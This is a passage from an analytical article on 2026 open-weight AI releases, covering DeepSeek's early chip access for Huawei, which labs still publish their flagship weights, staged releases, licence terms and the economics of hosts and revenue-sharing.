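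Bargaining may have played a part too. Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which Huawei provides chips and DeepSeek provides a leading model and the engineering skill to make those chips useful. A head start over Nvidia would make the exchange more valuable to Huawei, which could advertise that China's best-known model worked on its chips from the first day. DeepSeek might hope to get chips sooner than other customers. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Those deliveries would fit the bargaining explanation, but Huawei would want DeepSeek as a customer even without such a bargain.

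Supply and bargaining together explain most of what DeepSeek did for Huawei. Why DeepSeek left out AMD remains unclear, but industrial policy is the most likely of the proposed explanations.

### Whether later releases repeated it

DeepSeek's next major release was V4.1-Flash, in September 2026. The company published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). It is unclear whether Chinese chipmakers again got the model first.

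Since then DeepSeek has publicly supported both countries' chips. On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its own services, with support for Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips in its live service. Chinese companies that buy Ascend chips can now start from working code, although they still have to add other components, such as load balancing, to offer a complete online service, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

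DeepSeek also published figures from that service. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash generates 138 tokens a second for each request on Huawei's chips, and half of all requests get their first token within 277 milliseconds. That is a good speed for inputs this long. DeepSeek chose which figures to publish, but they come from real traffic, so they are more informative than the launch-day claims for V4.

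The closest parallel from another developer is SenseTime's small SenseNova Loop-9B model. More than ten Chinese chipmakers supported it from launch day, according to the *Global Times* article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). Supporting it that soon almost certainly required early access, but there is no indication that SenseTime excluded American chipmakers.

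### What the case means for the two risks

Pre-release optimisation makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but not more capable. V4 didn't put a Chinese lab in the lead. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the best models, and CAISI later estimated that the model was about eight months behind overall.

The case could still affect the race through the supply of chips. The more users DeepSeek serves with Huawei's chips, the more Nvidia chips it has free for training and experiments. American export controls would then slow DeepSeek down less, even if Huawei's chips remained poor at training. DeepSeek also hopes to use the Ascend 950 as the main chip for training V5 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

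Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, worries more broadly that Chinese developers will stop building on American technology. He said in April that if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", as quoted in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. That did not quite happen, because users got V4 on Nvidia and Huawei chips at the same time. But in 15 months Huawei had gone from having no working software on R1's release day to offering a usable service for V4.

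As for the other risk, DeepSeek favoured Chinese chipmakers and still published its strongest model. Transpacifica points out that it did so shortly after Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time. An alliance with a chipmaker may even encourage a lab to keep publishing. Huawei sells more chips if many companies can host a popular model. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could plan to offer V4 on their own Huawei chips because they expected to be able to download it. The incentive would be weaker if DeepSeek used nearly all of Huawei's output itself.

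### Other ways to restrict early access

American labs also restrict access, but they select customers rather than chipmakers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China or other unsupported countries. The rule excludes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even though Anthropic serves other customers there. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview further by choosing which organisations could use it.

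| Basis for access | Example | What the others lose | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's country | DeepSeek's V4 | Time to tune their chips before release | On publication of the weights, though catching up takes longer |
| Customer's ownership | Anthropic's 2025 rule | All authorised use of Claude | When Anthropic changes the rule |
| Vetting by the developer | Claude Mythos Preview | Use of the strongest model | When Anthropic offers it, or a similar model, more widely |

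Anthropic's restrictions hurt the excluded customers more than DeepSeek's hurt Nvidia or AMD. A company Anthropic turns away can't use the model at all, while AMD could begin catching up on 24 April. Anthropic has also given security reasons for its restrictions, whereas DeepSeek has never explained its own.

DeepSeek could restrict access much more severely by giving Huawei the weights and never publishing them. AMD could then no longer get the weights by waiting for their public release, and customers outside China would depend on whichever companies DeepSeek and Huawei chose to supply.

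## Which developers still publish their strongest models

Open-weight releases are declining by some measures but not by others. The best open-weight model of December 2026 is far stronger than the best one of 2025. Fewer established labs publish their top model than in mid-2025, although the number has recovered a little since April 2026. The licence on the strongest open model has become stricter. Nobody seems to have counted releases consistently enough to show whether their number is rising or falling.

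The number of open-weight releases can rise while the share of labs that publish their best model falls. This happens if a lab withholds its flagship's weights and publishes five small models instead. The capability of the best open model can depend on one company, because a single strong release raises it even if every other lab withholds its best model.

### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba has an uneven record, though it is the usual example of a lab moving away from open weights. It had published Qwen weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence since 2023. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became the company's first major model to launch without downloadable weights.

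Five months later Alibaba published another big model, Qwen3.5, which appeared on Hugging Face on 16 February under an open-source licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba releases multimodal Qwen3.5 mixture of experts model* (2026). Alibaba said it could outperform GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus at some tasks. Around the start of April, the company released three closed models within three days: an image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus, which it designed for agent tasks. Jordamøn wrote that every frontier release since Qwen3-Max had been available only through the API, which is true only if Qwen3.5 doesn't count as a frontier release.

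The closures went beyond language models. Alibaba published the weights of its video models WAN 2.1 and 2.2 but offered versions 2.5 to 2.7 only as a commercial service. More than 100 developers backed a question on GitHub about whether Alibaba would release the 2.5 weights, but it had not done so by April.

Qwen3.7-Max, the next flagship, was also closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. On 2 August Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and within a week it published the weights, along with those of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that no earlier model in the Max tier had been downloadable. The open version handles only text, while the version Alibaba's own customers use also handles images.

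Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November, again without weights, and said smaller versions would be available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The company says Qwen4-Max beats Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests.

Alibaba therefore counted among the labs that publish their best model in late August, but not in July or December. It has been more consistent with smaller models, keeping a promise it made in the spring to continue publishing "developer-friendly sizes". One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 180 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the open version of August's flagship, and scores slightly higher on an index from Artificial Analysis. People who can't download Qwen4-Max can still download a model about as good as the previous flagship.

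### The other Chinese labs

The table shows whether each company's strongest language model had public weights on two dates in 2026. The last column, from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, gives the score of the company's best large open model on version 1 of the Progress Index. This index, like Epoch's, uses item response theory.

| Developer | End of April 2026 | Early December 2026 | Best open model's score |
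|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Open (Kimi K2.6) | Open (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 341 |
| Tencent | Closed (Hunyuan) | Open (Hy4) | 327 |
| DeepSeek | Open (V4-Pro) | Open (V4.1-Flash) | 324 |
| Z.ai | Mixed (GLM-5-Turbo closed) | Unclear (GLM-5.3 open, GLM-5.4 newer) | 323 |
| Xiaomi | Open (MiMo-V2.5-Pro) | Open (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 321 |
| Alibaba | Closed (Qwen3.6-Plus) | Closed (Qwen4-Max) | 320 |
| MiniMax | Open (M2.7) | Open (M3.1-Flash) | 318 |
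| ByteDance | Closed | Closed | None listed |

Tencent has made the clearest move towards openness. In April, ChinaTalk reported that customers could get Tencent's flagship Hunyuan models only through its cloud service. At Hy4's launch on 4 November, Tencent (2026) said it would release the weights "in the coming days". Artificial Analysis now lists Hy4 as downloadable and ranks it second among large open models.

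Z.ai is harder to classify. It kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in the spring but published GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems, as the reporters Ding and Anderson describe. GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November, and in early December it was still unclear whether anyone outside Z.ai could download it.

Four of the eight companies clearly published their strongest model in April and five in December, or six if GLM-5.4 counts as open. Since mid-2025, however, Alibaba and Baidu have left the group and only Tencent has clearly joined. Baidu published Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 but kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. Alibaba's departure matters more than a simple count shows, because its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world.

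### American and European models

Meta was once the main Western supplier of open weights. It turned to closed models after Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, which left a gap in that supply, according to *Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines launches an open-weight AI model* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Meta has since released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, but its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, are closed.

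OpenAI is in a similar position. It never meant its two gpt-oss models, now more than a year old, to match its best closed ones. By July 2026 the larger one scored 24 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 29 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 38. Thinking Machines' newly released Inkling scored 41, the highest of any American open-weight model at the time.

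Inkling comes from Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up whose founder, Mira Murati, was OpenAI's chief technology officer. Thinking Machines generated training data for Inkling partly with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

Nvidia publishes the most complete packages. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, it released the weights, training data, training recipes and reinforcement learning environments, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. An organisation with enough chips could therefore try to repeat the training, which is impossible with most Chinese models. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is much smaller, with 120 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich mittelgroßer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (40B-150B)* gives it 26 points but doesn't specify the version of the index. Nvidia is also preparing its next family of open models, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters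 the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

All of these models are far behind the best Chinese one. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index at its launch on 5 November. Artificial Analysis said in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that this would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 or 47 on what appears to be the same version, about 15 points higher.

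Two newer releases may have narrowed the gap. In late October, the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token.

Amazon (2026) compared these models on several tests, including AutomationBench-AA, which covers work in business software. The scores for that test come from an independent public leaderboard. K3.1 Pro scored 73.3 and Ergo 70.0, ahead of Mistral Large 4 at 57.8, Muse Spark Open at 49.7 and Inkling 2 Small at 45.6. Inkling 2 Small came last of these five despite ranking well on the broader index, so a single test is a poor guide to overall ability.

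Ergo did worse on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific research, scoring 21.3 against K3.1 Pro's 35.7. None of the other American and European open models in the comparison reached 4.

Amazon's best result for Ergo was on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, where Ergo scored 65.4, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. The test is more informative than most public ones because Amazon kept the tasks out of the training data and no competitor could have prepared for them. But Amazon's engineers know better than anyone else what such tasks look like.

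Most of the Western companies that publish their strongest models, including Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Mistral, trail the leading labs. That fits the idea that openness suits labs that are trying to catch up. Ergo will be a useful test of this idea, since Amazon plans to train larger models and has the money to compete at the frontier.

### Launching first and publishing later

Several labs now launch a model as a closed service and publish the weights days or weeks later. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the company had promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them on 4 November, 12 days after launch, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It had released K3's weights 11 days after that model's launch on 16 July. DeepSeek,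 by contrast, published V4's weights on launch day.

At the start of a staged release, the developer keeps as much control as it would over a closed model, and outside testers can examine the model before the weights are released. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds possible intermediate steps, such as letting customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers or giving vetted security teams access. At each step, the company intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so it could stop before releasing the weights.

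Thinking Machines followed this plan with Inkling 2 Small. It launched the model with closed weights and said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to publish them the next week, after outside organisations had finished their safety tests. By 1 December Amazon was counting the model among its open-weight competitors, so the weights had presumably come out.

Moonshot gave a date for publication, which helps customers plan but makes it harder to stop the release if tests go badly. Thinking Machines made publication depend on the test results. This gives its customers less certainty, but the delay does more for safety if the company is willing to act on what the testers find. A staged release also gives governments a short time to block publication, which matters now that China is considering export controls on models.

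A launch without weights is weak evidence that a lab is moving away from open weights. Between 23 October and 16 November, Moonshot, Tencent, Thinking Machines and Alibaba all launched models that nobody could yet download. The first three promised to release those models' weights. Alibaba promised only weights for smaller models, which is a much better reason to call Qwen4-Max closed than the lack of a download at launch.

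The delay makes little difference to how far open models trail closed ones. If the best closed model is four months ahead of K3.1 Pro when K3.1 Pro launches on the API, people who need the weights are about four and a half months behind when they get them. The delay matters more to hosting companies, which can't sell the model until its weights are released. For 12 days Moonshot controlled all sales of K3.1 Pro. Later in November, Artificial Analysis listed more than a dozen services offering it.

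### How good the best open model is

In April 2025, the best open-weight model, an updated DeepSeek V3, scored 22 on the Intelligence Index, while the leading closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 35. Artificial Analysis, which reported these scores a year later, found that the gap had since shrunk from 13 points to 6.

The best open model has kept improving since. On the version of the index in use in October, K3.1 Pro scored 11 points more than July's K3. Franzen shows that the improvement was uneven. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other work at a computer's command line, but only from 23% to 25% on a set of research-level physics problems. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, which often helps most with practical tasks that a computer can check.

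K3.1 Pro appears to rank lower in real use than on the Intelligence Index. Agent Arena, from the operators of Arena, ranks models on long tasks that people give them, using signals such as users' complaints, their confirmation that a task is complete and the number of commands that fail. K3.1 Pro had more than 17,500 sessions and came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Its estimated improvement over the average model was 5.1%, up from K3's 0.9%.

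This measure of openness has risen the most, but it depends heavily on Moonshot. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is 14 points ahead of Tencent's Hy4 on the Progress Index, while the best open models from the other five companies with scores in the table are within nine points of Hy4. Users could switch to a model of about the same quality if Tencent or any of those five stopped publishing, but if Moonshot stopped, the best open model would be noticeably weaker once K3.1 Pro was out of date.

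### Stricter terms for the strongest model

Moonshot's licence has become stricter as its models have improved. In July 2025, Kimi K2's licence required only that very large products using the model display its name. K3.1 Pro's licence keeps that condition and adds one for companies that offer the model to others as a service. According to Metro Libre, those that take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

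The new threshold of $20 million in revenue a year is a twelfth of the $20 million a month at which a product has to display the name. Most companies that run K3.1 Pro for their own use won't notice the change. But a large cloud provider now needs consent from Moonshot, which competes with it for customers. Competition between hosts is one of the main things keeping open models cheap, so this condition could eventually raise prices for users.

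In April, all three leading open models, from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, had licences that Artificial Analysis called permissive. Since November, users of the most capable open model have had to accept Moonshot's conditions. Those who want the fewest conditions can choose DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which has the MIT licence but scores 17 points lower on the Progress Index.

American developers' licence terms vary too. Thinking Machines chose Apache 2.0 for Inkling 2 Small. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, which lets people run, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon can't switch off a downloaded copy if its user breaks the policy, but a company's lawyers would still have to take the policy seriously.

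It isn't possible to say whether licences in general have become stricter. The closest thing to a standard measure is Artificial Analysis's Openness Index, which awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Up to six of those points are for data, so a developer could tighten its licence and still raise its score by disclosing more about how it trained the model.

### Counting releases

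The number of releases is the measure people most often have in mind, but it is the hardest to define. Developers publish the same model in several sizes and update it without changing its name much. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 could count as one release or at least three, and DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October, a month after its launch. A count of every variant would mostly reflect how developers package their models. A count based on news reports would be no better, because they cover recent and large models much more thoroughly than old and small ones.

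But the supply of large American open-weight models has grown. At the end of April, the two best open-weight models from outside China were Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super, and neither was in the top ten. Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling, Inkling 2 Small and Ergo have all come out since. Chinese labs have not slowed down. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on the same day Tencent launched Hy4. The next day Nanbeige, a much smaller Chinese developer, released a 33-billion-parameter open model that matched Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index.

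## Commercial reasons to stop publishing weights

A lab that publishes its weights pays for the training and then competes with companies that didn't pay for it. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to the model, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it, which leaves little money for training the next one. Chinese labs have mostly accepted this because they were behind and had few sales to lose. Since July 2026, some have been asking hosting companies for a share of the revenue, which could let them keep publishing but could also make it easier to stop.

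### How hosts take the revenue

Z.ai published the weights of its small GLM-5.3-Flash model in August 2026. Its own price was already low, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026). A day after the release, 12 companies were offering the model through OpenRouter. Twenty days later, 26 were, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%. Total use grew by 17%, but the amount Z.ai served fell by 70%. These figures come from an Epoch AI study described in InoSMI's *Дар всему человечеству* (2026), which also reports that DeepSeek gets only about 8% of what OpenRouter's customers spend on DeepSeek's models.

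OpenRouter is designed to make switching between hosts easy, so a lab probably retains a larger share of its customers outside OpenRouter, especially in China. But hosting other companies' models has become a big business. Two American hosts, Together AI and Fireworks, have each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). Z.ai reached the same level only in July.

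Open models also bring in little money relative to their use. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August they processed 56% of the tokens that went through Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many models, but received 14% of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost almost eight times as much on average.

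Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to run the service, but before paying for research and training. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's at 85% for Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's API business had a gross margin of 24.6% in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek is an exception among open developers, with a margin of 70% to 80%, because its models are cheap to run. A lab can therefore publish its weights and still have a high margin, but DeepSeek earns that margin on only a small part of its models' total use.

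### An example with numbers

Suppose a lab spends $200 million on training a model. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) gives about that figure for a frontier open-weight model. The other numbers here are invented. Running the model costs $0.50 per million tokens. If the lab publishes the weights, hosts compete until the price is $0.70, which leaves a margin of $0.20, and people use 2,000 trillion tokens before something better replaces the model. All the companies serving it then earn $400 million between them, and a lab with a share s of the use earns

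s × $400 million

The lab recovers its training cost if s is at least 50%. At Z.ai's 22%, it would earn $88 million, $112 million less than the training cost.

The lab has spent the $200 million whether or not it publishes the weights, so its decision should be based on how much it could earn by keeping the model closed. That amount depends on the lab's position.

| Lab | Tokens sold if closed | Margin per million tokens | Income if closed | Share of use at which publishing earns as much |
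|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known follower | 100 trillion | $0.50 | $50 million | 12.5% |
| Established lab near the frontier | 600 trillion | $0.50 | $300 million | 75% |
| Leader | 600 trillion | $1.00 | $600 million | 150%, which is impossible |

With a 22% share, the follower still loses money on the model, but publishing reduces the loss by $38 million. The established lab would give up $212 million by publishing. The leader would be worse off even if it kept every customer, because it can charge extra only while nobody else sells the same model.

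Publishing can also bring in money indirectly, for example through cloud sales. If this income were $100 million, every share in the last column would fall by 25 percentage points. The follower should then publish even if it served no one, the established lab would need a 50% share, and publishing would still not be profitable for the leader at any share.

Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee a profit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably failed to recover the cost of developing GPT-5 in the four months before its successor arrived. A Chinese lab that stopped publishing to save its finances could easily lose its users and still make a loss.

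### What publishing earns

The main benefit of publishing weights is that it gets people to try the model. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and the response was so poor that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a blog on Chinese technology. By July 2026 Kimi K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot's models had also become much better by then, so openness alone doesn't explain the attention.

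Publishing weights matters more for customers outside China, many of whom won't send confidential data to a Chinese company. Thorbecke notes that Singapore's government builds on Qwen. It would presumably be more reluctant to depend on a service run from Hangzhou.

Outsiders also improve published models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. By then, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most are probably worthless to Alibaba, but it can learn what users want from the popular ones without paying for market research, and its engineers can copy any technique that works. Competitors can copy these techniques too, which is one reason the benefit is hard to price.

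Publishing can also help a lab recruit, because engineers can study its work before applying. Thorbecke cites a former GitHub employee who credits China's open-source culture with training many of its AI researchers. But someone who learned from DeepSeek's code may well take a job at ByteDance, which publishes none of its best models.

Alibaba has the clearest way to make money from open models, because it can sell the computing power to run them. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that the company's chairman, Joe Tsai, told a Hong Kong audience in November 2025, "We don't make money from AI", meaning the models themselves. Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years and has promised to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models locally will also need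 cloud computing for their products, according to Jordamøn. They could buy it from another provider, though, and Moonshot has no large cloud business of its own.

The remaining benefit is that cheap open models put pressure on richer rivals. K3's listed prices are about a third of those of Anthropic's Fable. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models can limit what closed labs charge without taking much of the market, because customers who could switch can ask for a better price. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, is among those that have switched. Its chief executive told The Information that it nearly halved its AI spending by steering employees towards cheaper models such as Kimi and GLM. Still, Anthropic's 85% margin on Opus 4.8 suggests that it hasn't had to give up much so far.

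### Why followers publish and leaders don't

Besides attention, publishing weights has other benefits that are worth more to a lab that is behind. A price war hurts a leader more than a follower, because the leader has high prices to protect and the follower's margins are already thin. A leader also reveals more by publishing, because its competitors can learn more from its model than it can from theirs.

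Chinese labs have a further reason to publish weights because they often can't serve their own customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers two days after K3's launch because it didn't have enough chips. Moonshot loses nothing when another host serves someone it would have turned away. Kyle Chan of Brookings makes this point in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Chan thinks American chip controls make publishing more attractive to Chinese labs but don't fully explain why they do it. The November rule on rented computing may have the same effect.

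Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, says that Chinese companies chose openness to compete as challengers and that their final goal is profit (quoted in Kim, *中 AI 키미, 오픈소스지만…대부분 사용자는 유료 이용*, a Korean account of a *New York Times* article). If Ding is right, a Chinese lab that took the lead would probably keep its best model closed, or at least hold back the weights until it had a better one to sell.

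Meta did something like this in October 2026, when it published Muse Spark Open three days after launching the stronger, closed Muse Wonder. Chinese labs fit the pattern less well. Moonshot publishes the strongest Chinese model, while ByteDance and usually Alibaba keep their best models closed. This is partly because Moonshot leads only in China and is still behind worldwide, while ByteDance and Alibaba have huge businesses of their own through which to sell a model.

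A leading Chinese lab might also have more reason to publish its weights than a leading American one. If foreign companies refused to use its API and it lacked the chips to serve them anyway, it would earn much less from a closed model than the $600 million in the example. But it could solve both problems without publishing by giving Amazon its weights under contract, and American customers could then use the model without sending anything to China. Amazon's Bedrock service already sells models from Anthropic and OpenAI that nobody can download. I think the follower argument is therefore a fairly good guide to what a leading Chinese lab would do, provided that Washington allowed such contracts.

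### How much money Chinese labs have

ChinaTalk blamed the closed releases of spring 2026 on a need for money. It pointed to a wide funding gap between Chinese and American labs. Western venture capital, six times the size of China's, was going only to American labs. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. SoftBank, a Japanese group and early backer of Alibaba, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese labs. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but barely begun to support the labs.

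Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Chinese labs have since raised far more. By October Moonshot had closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, up from $31.5 billion earlier in the year, and was preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. DeepSeek had set out to raise 50 billion yuan, but so many investors wanted to take part that it was close to raising at least 80 billion, or about $12 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg for these figures, gives private-market values of $954 billion for OpenAI and $1.32 trillion for Anthropic. The gap is still enormous, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their strongest models, and this evidently didn't deter investors.

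Stock-market investors have also tolerated open weights, though nervously. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January. Z.ai sold its shares at HK$116.20, and on 22 June they briefly reached HK$2,980. When Moonshot launched K3 in July, Z.ai's shares fell by 40% in two days, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of August they stood at HK$1,195, still more than ten times the original price. The July fall is evidence against the idea that closing a model protects a company's income, because K3 would have been just as much of a threat if Z.ai had kept every GLM model closed.

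Z.ai's accounts are the best public evidence on whether a Chinese lab that publishes most of its models can make money from its API. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) goes through the first half of 2026:

- API revenue rose more than 27-fold to 825 million yuan, which was 86.5% of all revenue.
- The API's gross margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%.
- Research and development cost 2.13 billion yuan, more than twice total revenue.
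- The adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, grew from 1.75 billion yuan to 1.96 billion.

In August alone, Z.ai's API platform took in about $130 million, or 900 million yuan, almost as much as the whole company had in the previous half-year. At the first half's margin, that leaves about 220 million yuan after running costs, but research had been costing about 355 million a month. To cover its research at that margin, Z.ai would need to sell about 60% more than it did in August. If it could run its models as cheaply as DeepSeek and get a 70% margin, August's sales would be more than enough. J.P. Morgan expects an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

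These calculations assume that research costs stay constant, which they almost certainly won't. The same report puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in late July, about 40 times Z.ai's in August. MiniMax is in a weaker position than Z.ai. Its revenue nearly quadrupled to $116.6 million in the first half, but its adjusted loss more than doubled.

### Charging for open weights

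A lab can keep some of the benefits of publishing and still charge the people most able to pay, for example by publishing small models and selling its flagship, as Alibaba usually does. People who want a model for a laptop or a robot wouldn't pay for the flagship's API anyway, so giving them a small one costs the lab little. But the free model may become good enough for paying customers too. Patience describes this problem at Meta, which has no cloud business to sell Muse Wonder through and has just given many of the model's potential buyers an alternative.

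A lab can also publish weights under a noncommercial licence, which allows research and private use but requires businesses to pay. This protects revenue better than other open-weight licences, but it drives away the start-ups whose products make a model popular.

Goldman Sachs suggested a narrower charge in July 2026, under which cloud companies would pay the developer to host its model. The bank called this "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Its analysts expected more Chinese labs to publish weights, with commercial terms attached, rather than retreat from openness, according to an extract in Økonomisk Ugebrev, a Danish business publication.

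The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* already had the $20 million threshold for hosts that K3.1 Pro's licence kept. The threshold counts all the revenue of a host and its affiliates, not just what they earn from K3, so Amazon would need an agreement before selling any access to the model. The rule also covers derivative works, so a host can't avoid it by fine-tuning K3 first. A company of any size can still use K3 internally without paying. The rule also exempts services that only pass requests on to other hosts, and finished products with the model built into particular features. A coding assistant based on K3 might therefore only have to credit Moonshot prominently.

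Moonshot asks for up to 30% of hosts' revenue from the model, according to a person who spoke to Reuters for *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*, published in The Indian Express. In the earlier example, a host charging $0.70 per million tokens would owe $0.21, which is more than its margin. To keep making $0.20, it would have to charge $1.00 and pay the lab $0.30. Suppose the higher price reduces total use by a quarter, to 1,500 trillion tokens, and the lab still serves 22% of it. The lab earns $165 million from its own customers and $351 million from hosts, or $516 million in all, compared with $88 million when hosts pay nothing. That is much more than the $300 million an established lab could make from a closed model, but less than the leader's $600 million.

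K3's prices at first fit this arithmetic. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers on OpenRouter, most of them charging the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Z.ai's hosts had no such reason to keep their prices up. But a price war would take longer than a day to develop, and few companies can run a model as large as K3 cheaply. Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October at $2 and $10, a third less than K3. Charging hosts therefore hasn't protected Moonshot from competing models.

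Some hosts have agreed to pay. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing deal in July, and DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, said hosts pay for help with running the model efficiently and for early access to the next version. A lab can therefore sell the kind of early access DeepSeek gave Huawei, even if it later publishes the weights. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September, and etnet's *亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026) described this as the revenue-sharing plan taking effect. Z.ai reportedly gets a share of what Amazon earns from GLM-5.3, and Alibaba planned to ask for a share of earnings from Qwen3.8-Max.

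Charging foreign hosts brings a new risk, because the US government can forbid a contract with Moonshot much more easily than a simple download. US courts might treat a download as a transfer of information that the government has little power to stop. Interconnected points out that the Commerce Department could block a contract as a transaction with a company from a hostile country, or that sanctions on Moonshot could make it illegal. The risk is real because the White House has accused Moonshot of stealing technology from Anthropic. If the government banned the contracts, Moonshot would lose the income, and American hosts would lose the right to sell K3 under its licence.

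### Whether China or its labs can afford openness

Thorbecke argued in April that China could lose more by giving up openness than by keeping it, because open models had spread Chinese technology around the world, helped developers learn from one another, and made it harder for OpenAI to justify its $852 billion valuation. ChinaTalk argued that the labs couldn't afford to keep their models open, and that even a spectacular V4 from DeepSeek wouldn't change that for the other labs.

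Most of the benefits Thorbecke describes go to China as a whole, but labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai pay for the training. A larger national supply of engineers or a lower share price at OpenAI doesn't give a lab money for chips. Each lab may therefore have good reason to stop publishing its weights, even if China would be worse off if they all stopped.

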